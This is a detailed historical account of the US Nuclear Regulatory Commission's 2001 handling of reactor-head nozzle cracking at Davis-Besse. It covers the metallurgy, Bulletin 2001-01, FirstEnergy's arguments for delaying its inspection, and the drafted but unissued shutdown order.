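# The NRC's 2001 decision not to order the Davis-Besse reactor shut down

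## The reactor head, its nozzles and the NRC's power to order a shutdown

Davis-Besse is a single-reactor nuclear power station at Oak Harbor, Ohio, on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo. In the autumn of 2001 its owner, FirstEnergy, disagreed with its regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about when to stop the reactor and look for cracks in the tubes that pass through its lid. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December, but set it aside when FirstEnergy agreed to stop on 16 February 2002. The inspection then showed that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the lid's thick steel as far as a thin inner lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, ranked this as the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

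The reactor ran without incident until it shut down. People have since argued about how the NRC reached its decision and how large a risk it accepted. Understanding the argument requires some knowledge of metallurgy and administrative law.

### How the reactor keeps its water in

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. The water that cools its fuel is about 605 degrees Fahrenheit and stays liquid only because the system holds it at more than 2,100 pounds per square inch. Pipes carry this water to a steam generator, where it heats a separate supply of water to make the steam that drives the turbines.

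Several barriers separate the radioactive fuel from the outside world, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. Metal tubing encloses the uranium fuel. The reactor vessel surrounds the core, and its wall is six inches of carbon steel with a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick. A steel containment structure inside a reinforced concrete building encloses the vessel. The vessel's lid, called the reactor vessel head, is a bolted cap 18 feet across, six inches thick and 80 tons in weight. The head's strength comes from its carbon steel, and the designers did not intend the lining to hold back the pressure by itself.

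Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through the Davis-Besse head. They carry the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The NRC's *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), known as Bulletin 2001-01, describes how builders installed the nozzles at a similar reactor, Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina. Each nozzle was made of alloy 600, a nickel alloy, and was about five feet long and four inches across. The builders chilled it to at least 140 degrees below zero so that it shrank, slid it into its hole and let it warm until it gripped the steel. They then welded it to the underside of the head. According to the NRC, all pressurized water reactors in the country have nozzles of similar design.

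The reactor coolant pressure boundary consists of the vessel, its head, the nozzles and the connected equipment that holds the pressurized water. A hole anywhere in it causes a loss-of-coolant accident. The pressure drops, the water turns to steam, and coolant pours into the containment while the fuel keeps giving off heat, which it does long after the nuclear reaction stops. Emergency pumps must then replace the lost water, first from storage tanks and later by recirculating what has spilled onto the containment floor. Water escapes faster through a wider hole. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* gives the usual classes, in which a small break is less than about two inches across, a medium break is up to about four, and a large break is anything wider. NRC analysts treated the loss of a nozzle from the head as a medium break. If the emergency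 systems fail to keep the fuel covered, it is likely to melt.

### Two kinds of crack

Alloy 600 cracks when it spends years under stress in hot reactor water. This is called primary water stress corrosion cracking, and it gets worse with time and higher temperatures. Operators in the United States and abroad began reporting leaks from alloy 600 parts in 1986, and by 1989 the NRC had identified the cause.

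For a long time, nearly all the cracks that inspectors found in nozzles were axial, running along the length of the tube. A nozzle with an axial crack leaks, but it stays in one piece and the weld still holds it. A circumferential crack runs around the tube and can cut it in two. If that happens above the weld, only the tight fit in the hole holds the upper part in place, and the water below pushes on it with a force of about 27,000 pounds (the pressure multiplied by the cross-section of a four-inch tube). The nozzle can then shoot out of the head, which engineers call nozzle ejection, and leave a hole through which coolant escapes. Circumferential cracks below the weld matter much less, because that end of the tube hangs inside the vessel and does not hold in the coolant.

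In November 1993 the NRC's staff concluded that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern. According to the NRC's later summary, the staff expected most cracks to be axial, and expected an axial crack to leak a lot of water well before the nozzle failed. They expected inspectors on routine rounds to notice such a large leak before it did much damage to the head, so most of their reasoning depended on the leak being large.

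Inspections at Oconee overturned that assumption early in 2001. At Unit 3, inspectors saw less than a cubic inch of boric acid around each of nine nozzles, yet two of the nine had circumferential cracks above the weld that ran 165 degrees, nearly halfway, around the tube. The cracks were so tight that little water came through. At other plants the nozzles might fit the head even more tightly, and a leak might then never reach the surface, where an inspector could see its residue.

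The two kinds of crack were also less separate than the 1993 reasoning required, because a leak that looked tolerable in itself could lead to the failure that regulators feared. At Oconee, the weld or the metal beside it had cracked first. Coolant then seeped into the narrow gap between nozzle and head and attacked the outside of the tube, where the circumferential cracks began. The NRC's staff suspected that boric acid became concentrated in this gap and that oxygen entered it, which would make cracks start more easily and grow faster.

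France and Japan had been stricter. GAO reported that France required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling, and to inspect more often once they found signs of cracking, until replacing the heads became cheaper. Japan replaced the heads it thought most susceptible before anyone had found cracks in them.

### Boric acid, dry and wet

Operators dissolve boric acid in the coolant because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A stainless steel lining keeps this water away from the vessel's carbon steel on the inside, but the outside has no such protection.

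Coolant escaping through a crack is several hundred degrees hot and usually flashes to steam when it reaches atmospheric pressure. It leaves a crust of dry boric acid crystals, which does not corrode steel. Engineers expected a leak on the hot reactor head to behave this way, so they saw white deposits there as a cleaning problem or, at worst, a sign that something above was dripping.

Sometimes, though, the water does not boil away at once. The acid then stays liquid, becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates, and corrodes carbon steel quickly. After two licensees (companies licensed to operate reactors) found serious corrosion on their reactor heads in 1987, an industry study estimated that the acid could corrode steel at up to four inches a year where coolant collects and concentrates at the vessel's surface temperatures. At that rate, it would go through a six-inch head in eighteen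 months. The NRC responded in 1988 by asking every operator of a pressurized water reactor to set up a programme against boric acid corrosion.

The NRC therefore had records of the danger well before 2001. GAO judged that the agency did not fully understand when leaking coolant would stay wet or how fast steel would corrode under different conditions. NRC staff largely treated nozzle cracking and corrosion as separate problems. They worried much more that a cracked nozzle might break than that coolant leaking from it might slowly corrode the surrounding steel.

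### What a reactor may leak

Every reactor's licence contains technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company may run the reactor. The specifications for coolant leaks allowed a reactor to lose up to one gallon a minute from sources that the operator had not identified, but they allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary itself. An operator who found such a leak had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours. A general design rule also requires the boundary to have an "extremely low probability of abnormal leakage", and the engineering code that the NRC has written into its regulations does not permit a crack right through a nozzle.

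Unidentified leakage was hard to measure accurately. Operators calculated it by estimating how much water the system should hold, comparing that with what it did hold, and subtracting every loss they could account for. The result varied from day to day and was sometimes negative. The limit was one gallon a minute, or 1,440 gallons a day. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole in its reactor head had leaked 0.025 gallon a minute, or 36 gallons a day, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC had set the limit in 1973, based on the instruments of the time. In 1993 its staff thought it prudent for the industry to consider better ways of detecting small leaks, but the NRC did not require them. It has since doubted that even the improved systems used in France and Sweden could detect a leak as small as a cracked nozzle may produce.

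This left the ban on boundary leaks weaker in practice than on paper. The ban applied in full once somebody had found a leak, but workers could inspect the nozzles properly only with the reactor shut down, because they had to reach the top of the head, which was often covered by insulation.

### The NRC and its offices

Five commissioners head the NRC. The President appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and one serves as chairman. Strictly speaking, "the Commission" means these five, and "the staff" means everyone below them, about 2,900 people in 2004. Most of the NRC's budget comes from fees charged to the companies and other users it regulates, which covered $546 million of the $626 million budget in fiscal year 2004.

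The Executive Director for Operations runs the NRC staff. William Travers, who held the post in 2001, sent the commissioners an information paper saying that the staff intended to issue Bulletin 2001-01 about five working days later. Under him, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, at headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, handled reactor licensing and technical safety questions, and it issued the bulletin. Region III, based in Lisle, Illinois, oversaw Davis-Besse and supervised the NRC inspectors who worked at the plant every day. The Inspector General conducted investigations from inside the agency but was independent of its management.

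### From a bulletin to an immediate shutdown

The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. This is the legal minimum, and neither the statute nor the NRC's rules define it numerically. In practice, NRC officials judge whether they have reasonable assurance that a plant will run without undue risk to the public. After 2002, a dispute arose over whether they may consider a company's costs in making that judgement.

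The NRC has several tools to secure that minimum, and a bulletin is one of the milder ones. It asks licensees for information on an urgent matter. Under 10 CFR 50.54(f) they must answer in writing and under oath, within 30 days in the case of Bulletin 2001-01, but they need not do anything to the plant. The NRC had once used bulletins to demand more, as in 1975, when it told operators of all licensed boiling water reactors, the other common American type, to complete an inspection for cracks within 20 days. A bulletin that only asks for information still carries a threat, because the stated purpose of the compulsory answer is to help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence.

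A confirmatory letter goes a step further and records what a licensee has agreed to do, but it still relies on the licensee's agreement. If the NRC wants something stronger, it can write the same promises into an order. A letter from the NRC (1983) to the Carolina Power & Light Company, for instance, enclosed orders "confirming your commitments" to make changes the company had promised the year before.

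An order binds the licensee whether or not it agrees, so the licensee has a right to a hearing. Chilk's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* records the commissioners' view, when they revised the procedure, that a demand for information need not carry that right. The current rule on orders, 10 CFR 2.202 (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*), requires the NRC to state either the violations it alleges or the "potentially hazardous conditions" that it considers sufficient grounds. The licensee has 20 days, unless the order sets another period, to reply under oath and to demand a hearing.

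Normally the licensee can have a hearing before a shutdown order takes effect. But the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, and the reactor then stays shut down while the order is contested. The licensee may ask the presiding officer to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order lacks "adequate evidence" and rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The NRC staff must persuade the officer that the evidence is adequate. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to spell out this division of the burden, which was less clear at the time of Davis-Besse.

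GAO described the NRC as able to shut down a plant when it is clear that the plant is both violating important safety requirements and posing a risk to the public. The text of 2.202 requires less, since a potential hazard can be enough. The NRC needs evidence of that hazard, but the rule does not require proof that a pipe or nozzle has already failed.

### How rare shutdown orders were

GAO counted only one enforcement order to shut an operating power plant in the NRC's 28 years, which concerned Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut within 36 hours, according to NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The Executive Director for Operations issued the order, which took effect immediately.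 NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explained that the agency "no longer had reasonable assurance" of safe operation. The plant stayed shut for two years, until the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

GAO's count of one shutdown order omits five plants in the eastern United States, presumably because their orders responded to a design error and not misconduct. The NRC ordered these plants shut on 13 March 1979 over doubts about whether their pipes would survive an earthquake, and those orders are the closer parallel to Davis-Besse because they too forced running reactors to stop over a safety concern. In the order for Surry Unit 1 in Virginia, Denton (1979), then director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, wrote that the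 computer program used to design the pipes had let earthquake loads in opposite directions cancel each other out. The NRC's staff had learned of the mistake on 8 March at a meeting about another plant, and Surry had the same engineering firm and the same program. Nobody had yet shown that any particular pipe at Surry was too weak, but five days after the meeting Denton gave the owner 48 hours to put the reactor into cold shutdown, citing adequate protection and the potential for serious harm.

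A second episode, in 1983, was even more like the Davis-Besse case. Inspectors had found cracks in the cooling pipes of at least 11 boiling water reactors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* reported that in July the commissioners ordered five more to shut down within 30 days and check for cracks. They seem to have relented almost at once, because the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card* lists a headline from the next day saying that the NRC "backs off" the order for one of the five, Brunswick in North Carolina. The staff then used the regulation behind the 2001 bulletin to ask one licensee, on 21 July, to justify continuing to run without the inspection, and on 9 August they met its representatives in public. According to the NRC's record, they discussed the cost of an earlier inspection, closer monitoring for leaks, a visual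 check during shutdown, and a warning to the operators to be ready for a loss of coolant. FirstEnergy and the staff discussed many of the same subjects eighteen years later. The 1983 talks ended with NRC orders, dated 26 August, that brought forward the inspections at all five reactors.

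## The request for inspections and FirstEnergy's answer, spring to October 2001

### What Duke Energy found at Oconee

On 18 February 2001, during a maintenance shutdown, Duke Energy workers inspected the reactor head at Oconee Unit 3 and saw the small deposits of boric acid that led them to the circumferential cracks. According to NRC's *Information Notice 2001-05* (2001), tests on the nine leaking nozzles found 47 flaws, which Duke took to be either axial cracks or circumferential cracks below the weld, and it began repairs. Its ultrasonic tests had detected the two long cracks above the weld, but the people who read the results mistook them for harmless surface crazing. Workers discovered the mistake only when they put dye on the repaired metal to look for remaining flaws. One crack had gone through the wall of its nozzle, and the other had come through in pinholes.

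Duke could see such small deposits because it had cleaned the head at its previous shutdown, removing old acid that had dripped from other equipment. On a dirty head, an inspector would have had little chance of spotting less than a cubic inch of fresh residue.

In April Duke found another circumferential crack, at Oconee Unit 2, but it was 1.26 inches long and went only 11 percent of the way through the wall. Operators had also found axial cracks at Oconee Unit 1 in November 2000 and at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 in February 2001. The industry's model had put the Arkansas reactor more than 15 years of full-power operation behind the plant most at risk, counting from January 1997, but its cracks were found about four years after that date.

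Until then the industry had treated nozzle cracking as mainly an economic issue. In 1996 its trade association, now called the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC a paper that made this assumption and gave licensees a method for deciding whether an inspection was worth its cost. After Oconee the NRC's staff began to reconsider their reassuring 1993 conclusion. They alerted licensees on 30 April through the information notice, which required no action, and spent the next two months questioning the industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, about its proposed response.

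The institute's experts argued that a leaking nozzle would leave visible residue on any plant's head. The staff did not accept this, because 43 plants had specified tighter fits between nozzle and head than Oconee and Arkansas had. The staff also did not accept the experts' estimate of how fast a crack would grow from the outside of a nozzle. The institute recommended that the more susceptible plants look for leaks if they already had a shutdown planned for autumn 2001. Davis-Besse had none planned for then, so under this recommendation FirstEnergy did not need to shut the reactor down early.

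### Ranking 69 reactors

The NRC nevertheless used the institute's method for deciding which reactors to worry about. Engineers combined each reactor's operating time and head temperature, the two things that drive the cracking, into a single measure of ageing. They then calculated how much longer the reactor would have to run before its nozzles had aged as much as those at Oconee 3 when Duke found the cracks. They expressed the result in effective full power years, each equal to a year of continuous running at full power.

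The NRC sorted the country's 69 operating pressurized water reactors into four groups and described a suitable inspection for each. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (Inspector General, 2002) gives the number of plants in the top two groups.

| Group | Distance from Oconee 3's condition | Plants | Inspection the NRC thought suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cracking | Not applicable | 5 | Test the full thickness of every nozzle, for instance by ultrasound |
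| High susceptibility | Less than 5 years | 7, including Davis-Besse | Look at every nozzle, after showing that a leak would be visible |
| Moderate susceptibility | 5 to 30 years | 57 in this group and the next | Look at every nozzle |
| Low susceptibility | More than 30 years | See above | Nothing beyond existing requirements |

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, citing the NRC, later reported 13 plants in the top two groups, but the Inspector General's figure of 12 matches the staff's dealings with individual licensees.

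The NRC staff wrote in Bulletin 2001-01 that the model behind the ranking had "large uncertainties and no predictive capability" and called it a starting point. The model accounted for the metal in the nozzles but not the welds, even though a weld had cracked first at Oconee.

A draft of FirstEnergy's reply to the bulletin, which Cook (2001) circulated inside the company under the title *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, placed Davis-Besse 3.1 years behind Oconee 3. Taken literally, that figure favoured waiting, because counting from March 2001, the reactor would not reach Oconee 3's condition until the spring of 2004, two years after FirstEnergy planned to refuel it. But the Arkansas reactor had already shown that such forecasts could be badly wrong. The ranking was good enough for deciding which heads to examine first, but much too rough for judging how long a particular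 head could safely wait.

### What the NRC could ask for

The NRC issued the bulletin on 3 August 2001. The agency asked every licensee for its ranking, a description of its nozzles and insulation, and an account of each head inspection in the past four years, including anything that had blocked the view. It also asked what inspections the licensee planned and when.

The staff wanted highly susceptible plants to undergo what they called a qualified visual examination. The licensee would first have to show, from the dimensions of its own nozzles, that a crack through any nozzle would let enough coolant reach the surface to leave a visible deposit. It would then have to look at every nozzle without insulation or old boric acid deposits in the way. If it could not meet these conditions, it could test the nozzles themselves.

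The bulletin mentions 31 December only in two questions, one for plants with known cracking and the other for highly susceptible plants. If a licensee did not plan to inspect before that date, the NRC asked it to explain why it believed the plant would continue to meet the regulations until the inspection. Since the regulations and licences forbade cracks through a nozzle, the licensee had to argue, without a new inspection, that its nozzles had no such cracks.

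The NRC said that it was not imposing a backfit, its term for a new requirement on an existing plant, and that it had not done the analysis a backfit would normally require. A sworn reply was compulsory, but a licensee could decline to supply some of the answers if it said so within the 30 days and justified an alternative.

This gave a reluctant licensee an advantage. The bulletin formally put the burden of explanation on the company, but the reactor could keep running while the company explained and while it answered any further questions from the staff. To stop the reactor, the staff would have to find grounds for an order and be ready to defend them at a hearing. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation told the Inspector General that each licensee had made a business decision. Some already had a shutdown planned for the autumn and could comply easily. The rest could either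 shut down early or try to build a technical case for waiting.

The staff could use shutdown orders to put pressure on licensees, and they began preparing to do so early. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002), an index of records released after a freedom of information request, lists an e-mail of 4 September about a meeting that day of an "Orders Task Group". FirstEnergy's formal reply to the bulletin has the same date. Staff told the Inspector General that they took a "dual track", in which they would keep talking to the licensees and consider any new evidence while preparing to order a shutdown at any plant that would not commit to inspecting by the end of the year.

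### Where 31 December came from

The staff told the Inspector General that they chose the date because it was the end of the year and gave licensees about five months to act. Most plants had neither the specialists nor the inspection equipment on site, and there would not have been enough of either if all 12 plants in the top two groups had tried to inspect at once. One engineer believed the country had only two sets of the equipment. The staff also wanted to spare licensees undue expense. They did not derive the date from a calculation of how fast cracks grow. Another engineer told the investigators that there was "no magical technical basis" for it and that any other date would have been just as relevant.

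These were sensible reasons for giving the industry until the end of the year, but they were of little use against a company that wanted three more months. In November the commissioners' technical assistants, who advise them on engineering questions, asked the staff why Davis-Besse could presumably run safely on 31 December but not the next day, and got no satisfactory answer. One assistant said the NRC "didn't make a case for saying why January 5th was worse".

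The Inspector General made this the second of five findings and thought the staff had let themselves be drawn into defending the wrong thing. The director had by then said in writing that he could not assure adequate protection without an inspection. If he was right, the reason to act was that nobody knew the condition of the nozzles, and that would not change between 31 December and 1 January.

The assistants' question was also a weaker objection to the staff's date than it sounded. It could be asked of any deadline for a danger that builds up gradually, because the risk changes little from one day to the next. FirstEnergy's preferred date had no better technical basis, since it was when the company planned to refuel. A more useful question was how many extra weeks of running with unexamined nozzles the NRC should accept, and on what evidence. The staff needed an estimate of the risk to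 answer that, and they had chosen their date without one.

The five commissioners rejected the finding as misleading. On 8 January 2003 the chairman, Richard Meserve, wrote on their behalf that the Inspector General had wrongly treated 31 December as an "inflexible deadline" (letter published with NRC's *Notice to Editors*, 2003). The bulletin had allowed later inspections if a licensee could justify them. In their view, FirstEnergy would inspect either way, by order or by agreement, and the staff had only to decide whether a later date was acceptable.

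The commissioners were right about the bulletin's wording, because both questions that mention the date are worded on the assumption that some licensees will miss it. In practice, though, the staff treated the date as a deadline, and a plant that would not commit to it risked a shutdown order. The commissioners did not dispute that the date lacked a technical basis. A licensee's right to justify a delay also did not mean that its particular justification was good enough.

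Later accounts also differed on how long FirstEnergy had asked to run the reactor. In June 2003 the Commission wrote that the company had submitted a justification for running from 31 December 2001 to 16 February 2002. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, pointed out in reply that FirstEnergy had originally asked to run until the end of March. The February date came only from the bargaining in late November.

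### FirstEnergy's case for waiting

In its letter of 4 September, FirstEnergy acknowledged that Davis-Besse was highly susceptible but said it would not carry out a qualified visual examination until the next refuelling, then scheduled for 30 March 2002. (Other documents from the time put it on 31 March or in April.) The company maintained that previous inspections, its own analyses and the industry's findings gave reasonable assurance that the plant could run safely until then.

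Cook's draft, written twelve days before the final letter, sets out the reasoning in detail. FirstEnergy had never identified a leaking nozzle at Davis-Besse. This was evidence that the nozzles were sound only if leaking coolant would reach the surface of the head and someone could recognise what it left there.

FirstEnergy used measurements from when the head was built to judge whether leaking coolant could get past the nozzles. At room temperature, the tightest nozzle was 0.0021 inches wider than the top of its hole, and the loosest had a gap of 0.0010 inches. But heat and pressure widen the holes when the reactor runs. The group of companies that owned reactors of the same make calculated that a typical nozzle would then have a gap of up to 0.0033 inches around it. The gap around the tightest nozzle at Davis-Besse would be somewhat smaller, but FirstEnergy still expected leaking coolant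 to get through. Leaks had reached the surface at Oconee and Arkansas, where the nozzles fitted almost as tightly.

The evidence from past inspections was harder to interpret. Workers inspected the head by pushing a small camera on a pole through 18 openings around the base of the structure above it. In April 1998, according to the draft, they saw an uneven layer of boric acid across the head, with lumps ranging from white to brown, and white streaks down the tubes. They scrubbed and vacuumed the head through the openings. In April 2000 they again found acid on the head. They looked at about 90 percent of the nozzles and saw no sign of leaks. They then washed the head as thoroughly as they could without exposing themselves to too much radiation.

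FirstEnergy blamed the acid on leaking flanges, the bolted joints above the head where the control rod drives attach to the nozzles. In 2000 a contractor had found five leaking flanges, and FirstEnergy had replaced their gaskets. The explanation was plausible, because coolant from a flange could run down the outside of a nozzle and leave streaks just like those in the videos. It was also hard to test, because the same deposits could hide a leak from the nozzle underneath. The NRC staff had anticipated this problem in the bulletin, which said that a licensee should assume any acid it could not trace to another source came from the nozzles. FirstEnergy claimed it could trace all of the acid, although its workers had not seen every nozzle.

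The company also limited what it promised in the draft. A colleague had suggested committing to test by other means any nozzle that workers could not see completely at the next refuelling, but Cook noted that he had left this out.

### A case built in instalments

Titles in the NRC's index show that FirstEnergy supplemented the letter repeatedly over the following weeks. FirstEnergy and the NRC arranged a conference call for 3 October. On 12 October a FirstEnergy employee sent the NRC a message about a computer analysis of the gaps around the nozzles. Company representatives visited the agency that month, and on 24 October the two sides met to discuss the request to delay the inspection. FirstEnergy sent the results of its past head examinations on 30 October and, around then, an assessment of the risk from cracked nozzles. In November the two sides held a closed meeting on the 8th, one on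 the 9th about the risk assessment, and one on the 14th about how quickly cracks would grow.

On 30 October the NRC's project manager for the plant had also sent more questions. Sands (2001), in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, wrote that the staff could not complete their review without the answers. By then, nearly three months had passed since the bulletin and two since the company's first reply.

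FirstEnergy also had practical objections to an early shutdown, which did not address whether the nozzles were sound. Its managers told the Inspector General that they had explained to senior NRC officials the cost of shutting down for an inspection and again a few months later to refuel. They said they had also warned that an autumn shutdown might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and that they would struggle to book the specialists and equipment. Inspecting outside a refuelling outage would also expose the inspectors to more radiation.

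FirstEnergy based its case mainly on the condition of the reactor head at the 1996, 1998 and 2000 refuellings, and it sent the NRC photographs from all three. NRC staff found the pictures too poor to justify an exception. In early November they arranged for FirstEnergy to go through its videotapes with them. They judged the evidence incomplete but offered in good faith, and did not yet know that FirstEnergy's letters overstated how thoroughly workers had been able to inspect the head.

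The results from other plants made the company's position harder to defend. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. By mid-November the owners of the other six had inspected the reactor heads as the NRC had asked, and had found cracks in nozzles or welds at all of them. At three of the plants, some of the cracks were circumferential. FirstEnergy had not persuaded the NRC staff that its reactor was different, and on 19 November the NRC's project manager wrote to the company that there was a "more than reasonable likelihood" that Davis-Besse had cracks too, although nobody knew how extensive they were.

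### The other reluctant plant

By 1 November, 10 of the 12 plants in the top two groups had either completed satisfactory inspections or agreed to shut down for them before the end of the year. Only Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook Unit 2 in Michigan had done neither.

The staff reached an agreement with D.C. Cook's owner by mid-November. They let the plant run until 19 January 2002, when the owner already planned to refuel it, and justified the extra 19 days by crediting the plant for time it had spent shut down earlier in the year. This treated 31 December as a rough limit on how long a reactor should run before a nozzle inspection, which was a better defence of the date than the one the commissioners' assistants heard. FirstEnergy was asking for 89 extra days, and Davis-Besse was now the only one of the 12 plants without an agreed inspection date.

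## The shutdown order drafted in November 2001

The NRC's staff started work on a shutdown order more than two months before Davis-Besse became the last plant without an agreed inspection date. An index of records that the NRC released in September 2002 lists a 12-page white paper of 10 September 2001 on the policy for issuing orders to nuclear utilities, and a shorter paper of 20 September on the grounds for such orders. By mid-October engineers were emailing one another drafts of the shutdown order, and they kept revising it with the agency's risk analysts and lawyers for another month. Someone also drafted a confirmatory order, which makes a licensee's own promises binding, but its title does not name a plant.

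On 16 November Samuel Collins, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, sent the order to William Travers, the Executive Director for Operations. At that point he was also proposing one for D.C. Cook. Travers's staff commented on the text, and five days later Collins sent a final version. In his covering memorandum, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, Collins (2001) dropped the order for D.C. Cook but wrote that FirstEnergy had not given enough information to justify running Davis-Besse past 31 December. He intended to issue the order five days after Travers told the commissioners about it. The staff would still consider any "new and relevant information", and would not need an order if FirstEnergy committed to shutting down and inspecting the reactor by the end of the year.

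Travers forwarded the papers the same day. In *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers (2001) gave the five commissioners the order "for information", without asking them to vote on it. He told them the staff would wait at least five working days before issuing it. With Thanksgiving in between, the earliest possible date was 29 November.

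By then most of the senior people concerned had approved the order. According to the record attached to Collins's memorandum, the heads of the risk assessment branch and the engineering division agreed to it on 8 November. The heads of enforcement and of reactor licensing followed on 9 November, as did a lawyer signing for Lawrence Chandler of the Office of the General Counsel. Their approval applied to the version of 16 November, and the staff noted that the technical content had hardly changed since.

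The press office was also preparing for the order. Another index of NRC records lists a two-page draft titled "NRC orders Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31" and e-mails from Victor Dricks on 20 and 21 November about the orders and a press release.

### The argument for a shutdown

The order was 18 pages long and in Collins's name, with the day in November left blank. None of its reasoning depended on the NRC knowing that Davis-Besse had a cracked nozzle.

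The staff began with how hard the cracks at Oconee had been to find. When specialists re-examined the ultrasonic records from Unit 3, one of the two cracks that ran 165 degrees around a nozzle still looked only 59 degrees long. Duke learned its true length by cutting into the metal during repairs. The staff also cited calculations that the nozzles there had leaked less than a gallon a year, far too little for a plant's leak monitors to detect.

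Under 10 CFR 50.55a, which adopts the engineering code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, operators had to look over the reactor head at every refuelling. They did not have to remove the insulation, clean off old boric acid or test the nozzles for cracks. The inspection was not designed to catch the few grams of acid that a cracked nozzle might leave, so a licensee could follow the rule exactly and miss the cracks.

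The staff then cited inspections at other plants, which since the bulletin had found cracks at North Anna, Crystal River, Three Mile Island and Surry, and a circumferential crack in another nozzle at Oconee 3. Nine of the ten plants inspected so far in the top two groups had cracks. The staff counted 13 plants in these groups, one more than the Inspector General did, probably because Crystal River 3 had joined them after its cracks became known in October. The staff acknowledged that no inspection had found a nozzle about to fail. But they thought plants differed so much, and so little was certain, that an uninspected plant might be in worse condition than any seen so far.

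Collins wrote in this part that the two other plants still to inspect would do so before 31 December. This was already out of date, because one of them must have been D.C. Cook, which his covering memorandum allowed to run until 19 January.

The order next listed how many of the 69 nozzles workers had seen during FirstEnergy's inspections: 65 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Of the 24 nozzles they did not see in 2000, they had last seen 15 in 1996 and had never seen four. A FirstEnergy draft in August had put the share seen in 2000 at about 90 percent, compared with 65 percent in the order. Collins added that the lighting and camera angles were too poor to reveal such small deposits, and that the inspections "may provide little or no insight" into the condition of the nozzles in any of the three years. FirstEnergy also could not show that the four nozzles nobody had seen had a gap through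 which coolant could escape, so even a clean surface around them would have proved little.

From all this Collins concluded that it was "reasonable to expect" that Davis-Besse could have significant cracks. He also thought it "highly probable" that the reactor was already leaking through its pressure boundary and therefore violating its technical specifications. The notes explaining those specifications treat a boundary leak of any size as unacceptable, because it may be a sign that the boundary is about to fail.

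Collins then found that a "potentially hazardous condition" existed, using the language of 10 CFR 2.202, the rule on orders. He wrote that without a timely inspection, he lacked reasonable assurance that adequate protection would continue.

The order would have required FirstEnergy to stop the reactor by 31 December and bring it to cold shutdown. The company would then have had to inspect every nozzle, either by the qualified visual examination described in the bulletin or by testing the metal. The reactor would have stayed in cold shutdown until the staff accepted the results. Collins could have relaxed or withdrawn any of these conditions if FirstEnergy showed good cause.

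The order was to take legal effect immediately, but if Collins had issued it on 29 November, FirstEnergy could have run the reactor for another 32 days. The owner of Surry had been given 48 hours in 1979. The long notice was also hard to reconcile with the statement that Davis-Besse was very probably leaking, since finding a leak would have obliged FirstEnergy to shut down within 36 hours. In effect, the staff were prepared to tolerate the hazard for one more month but not for the four that FirstEnergy wanted. That may have been sensible, but the order included no calculation to support it.

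### Five principles borrowed from licence amendments

FirstEnergy had done the head inspections the regulations required, so the staff had to explain why they could demand more. The NRC normally presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is adequately safe. January 2001 guidance on licence amendment requests allowed the staff to set that presumption aside in a "special circumstance". The staff decided that this situation qualified because the required inspections could not reliably reveal the cracks.

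They then applied five safety principles from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC had written for companies that wanted to change the terms of their licences. The NRC had no guidance specific to shutdowns. According to GAO, the deputy executive director responsible for reactors at the time said that this was the first time the NRC had used the method for an operational decision, and that managers saw Davis-Besse as a way for the staff to learn it.

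GAO found that the staff had concluded by mid-September that Davis-Besse met the first principle and failed the other four. Two months of letters, meetings and videotapes from FirstEnergy did not change any of these findings, and Collins repeated them in the order.

The staff briefed Travers's office on 29 November and the commissioners' technical assistants the next day. They went through the principles again, this time to explain why they no longer planned to issue the order. The anti-nuclear group NIRS obtained the slides, and its letter *Regarding Commission Response of June 09, 2003* (2003), sent to the NRC's new chairman, sets out the slides' conclusions.

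| Principle | Verdict in the draft order | Verdict in the slides of late November |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets current regulations | Met, because FirstEnergy had done the inspections required | Not met, because an inspection would show violations of the technical specifications and design criteria |
| Defence in depth remains | Not met, because the required inspections could miss flaws that might break one of the three barriers | Not met, because one barrier was probably degraded |
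| Safety margins are sufficient | Not met, because a nozzle could fail before anyone noticed a leak | Margins probably reduced |
| Core damage frequency rises only slightly | Not met, because the staff could not show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough | Only a small increase |
| Somebody monitors the basis of the risk estimate | Not met, because nobody could check FirstEnergy's assumptions without an inspection | Not until the inspection |

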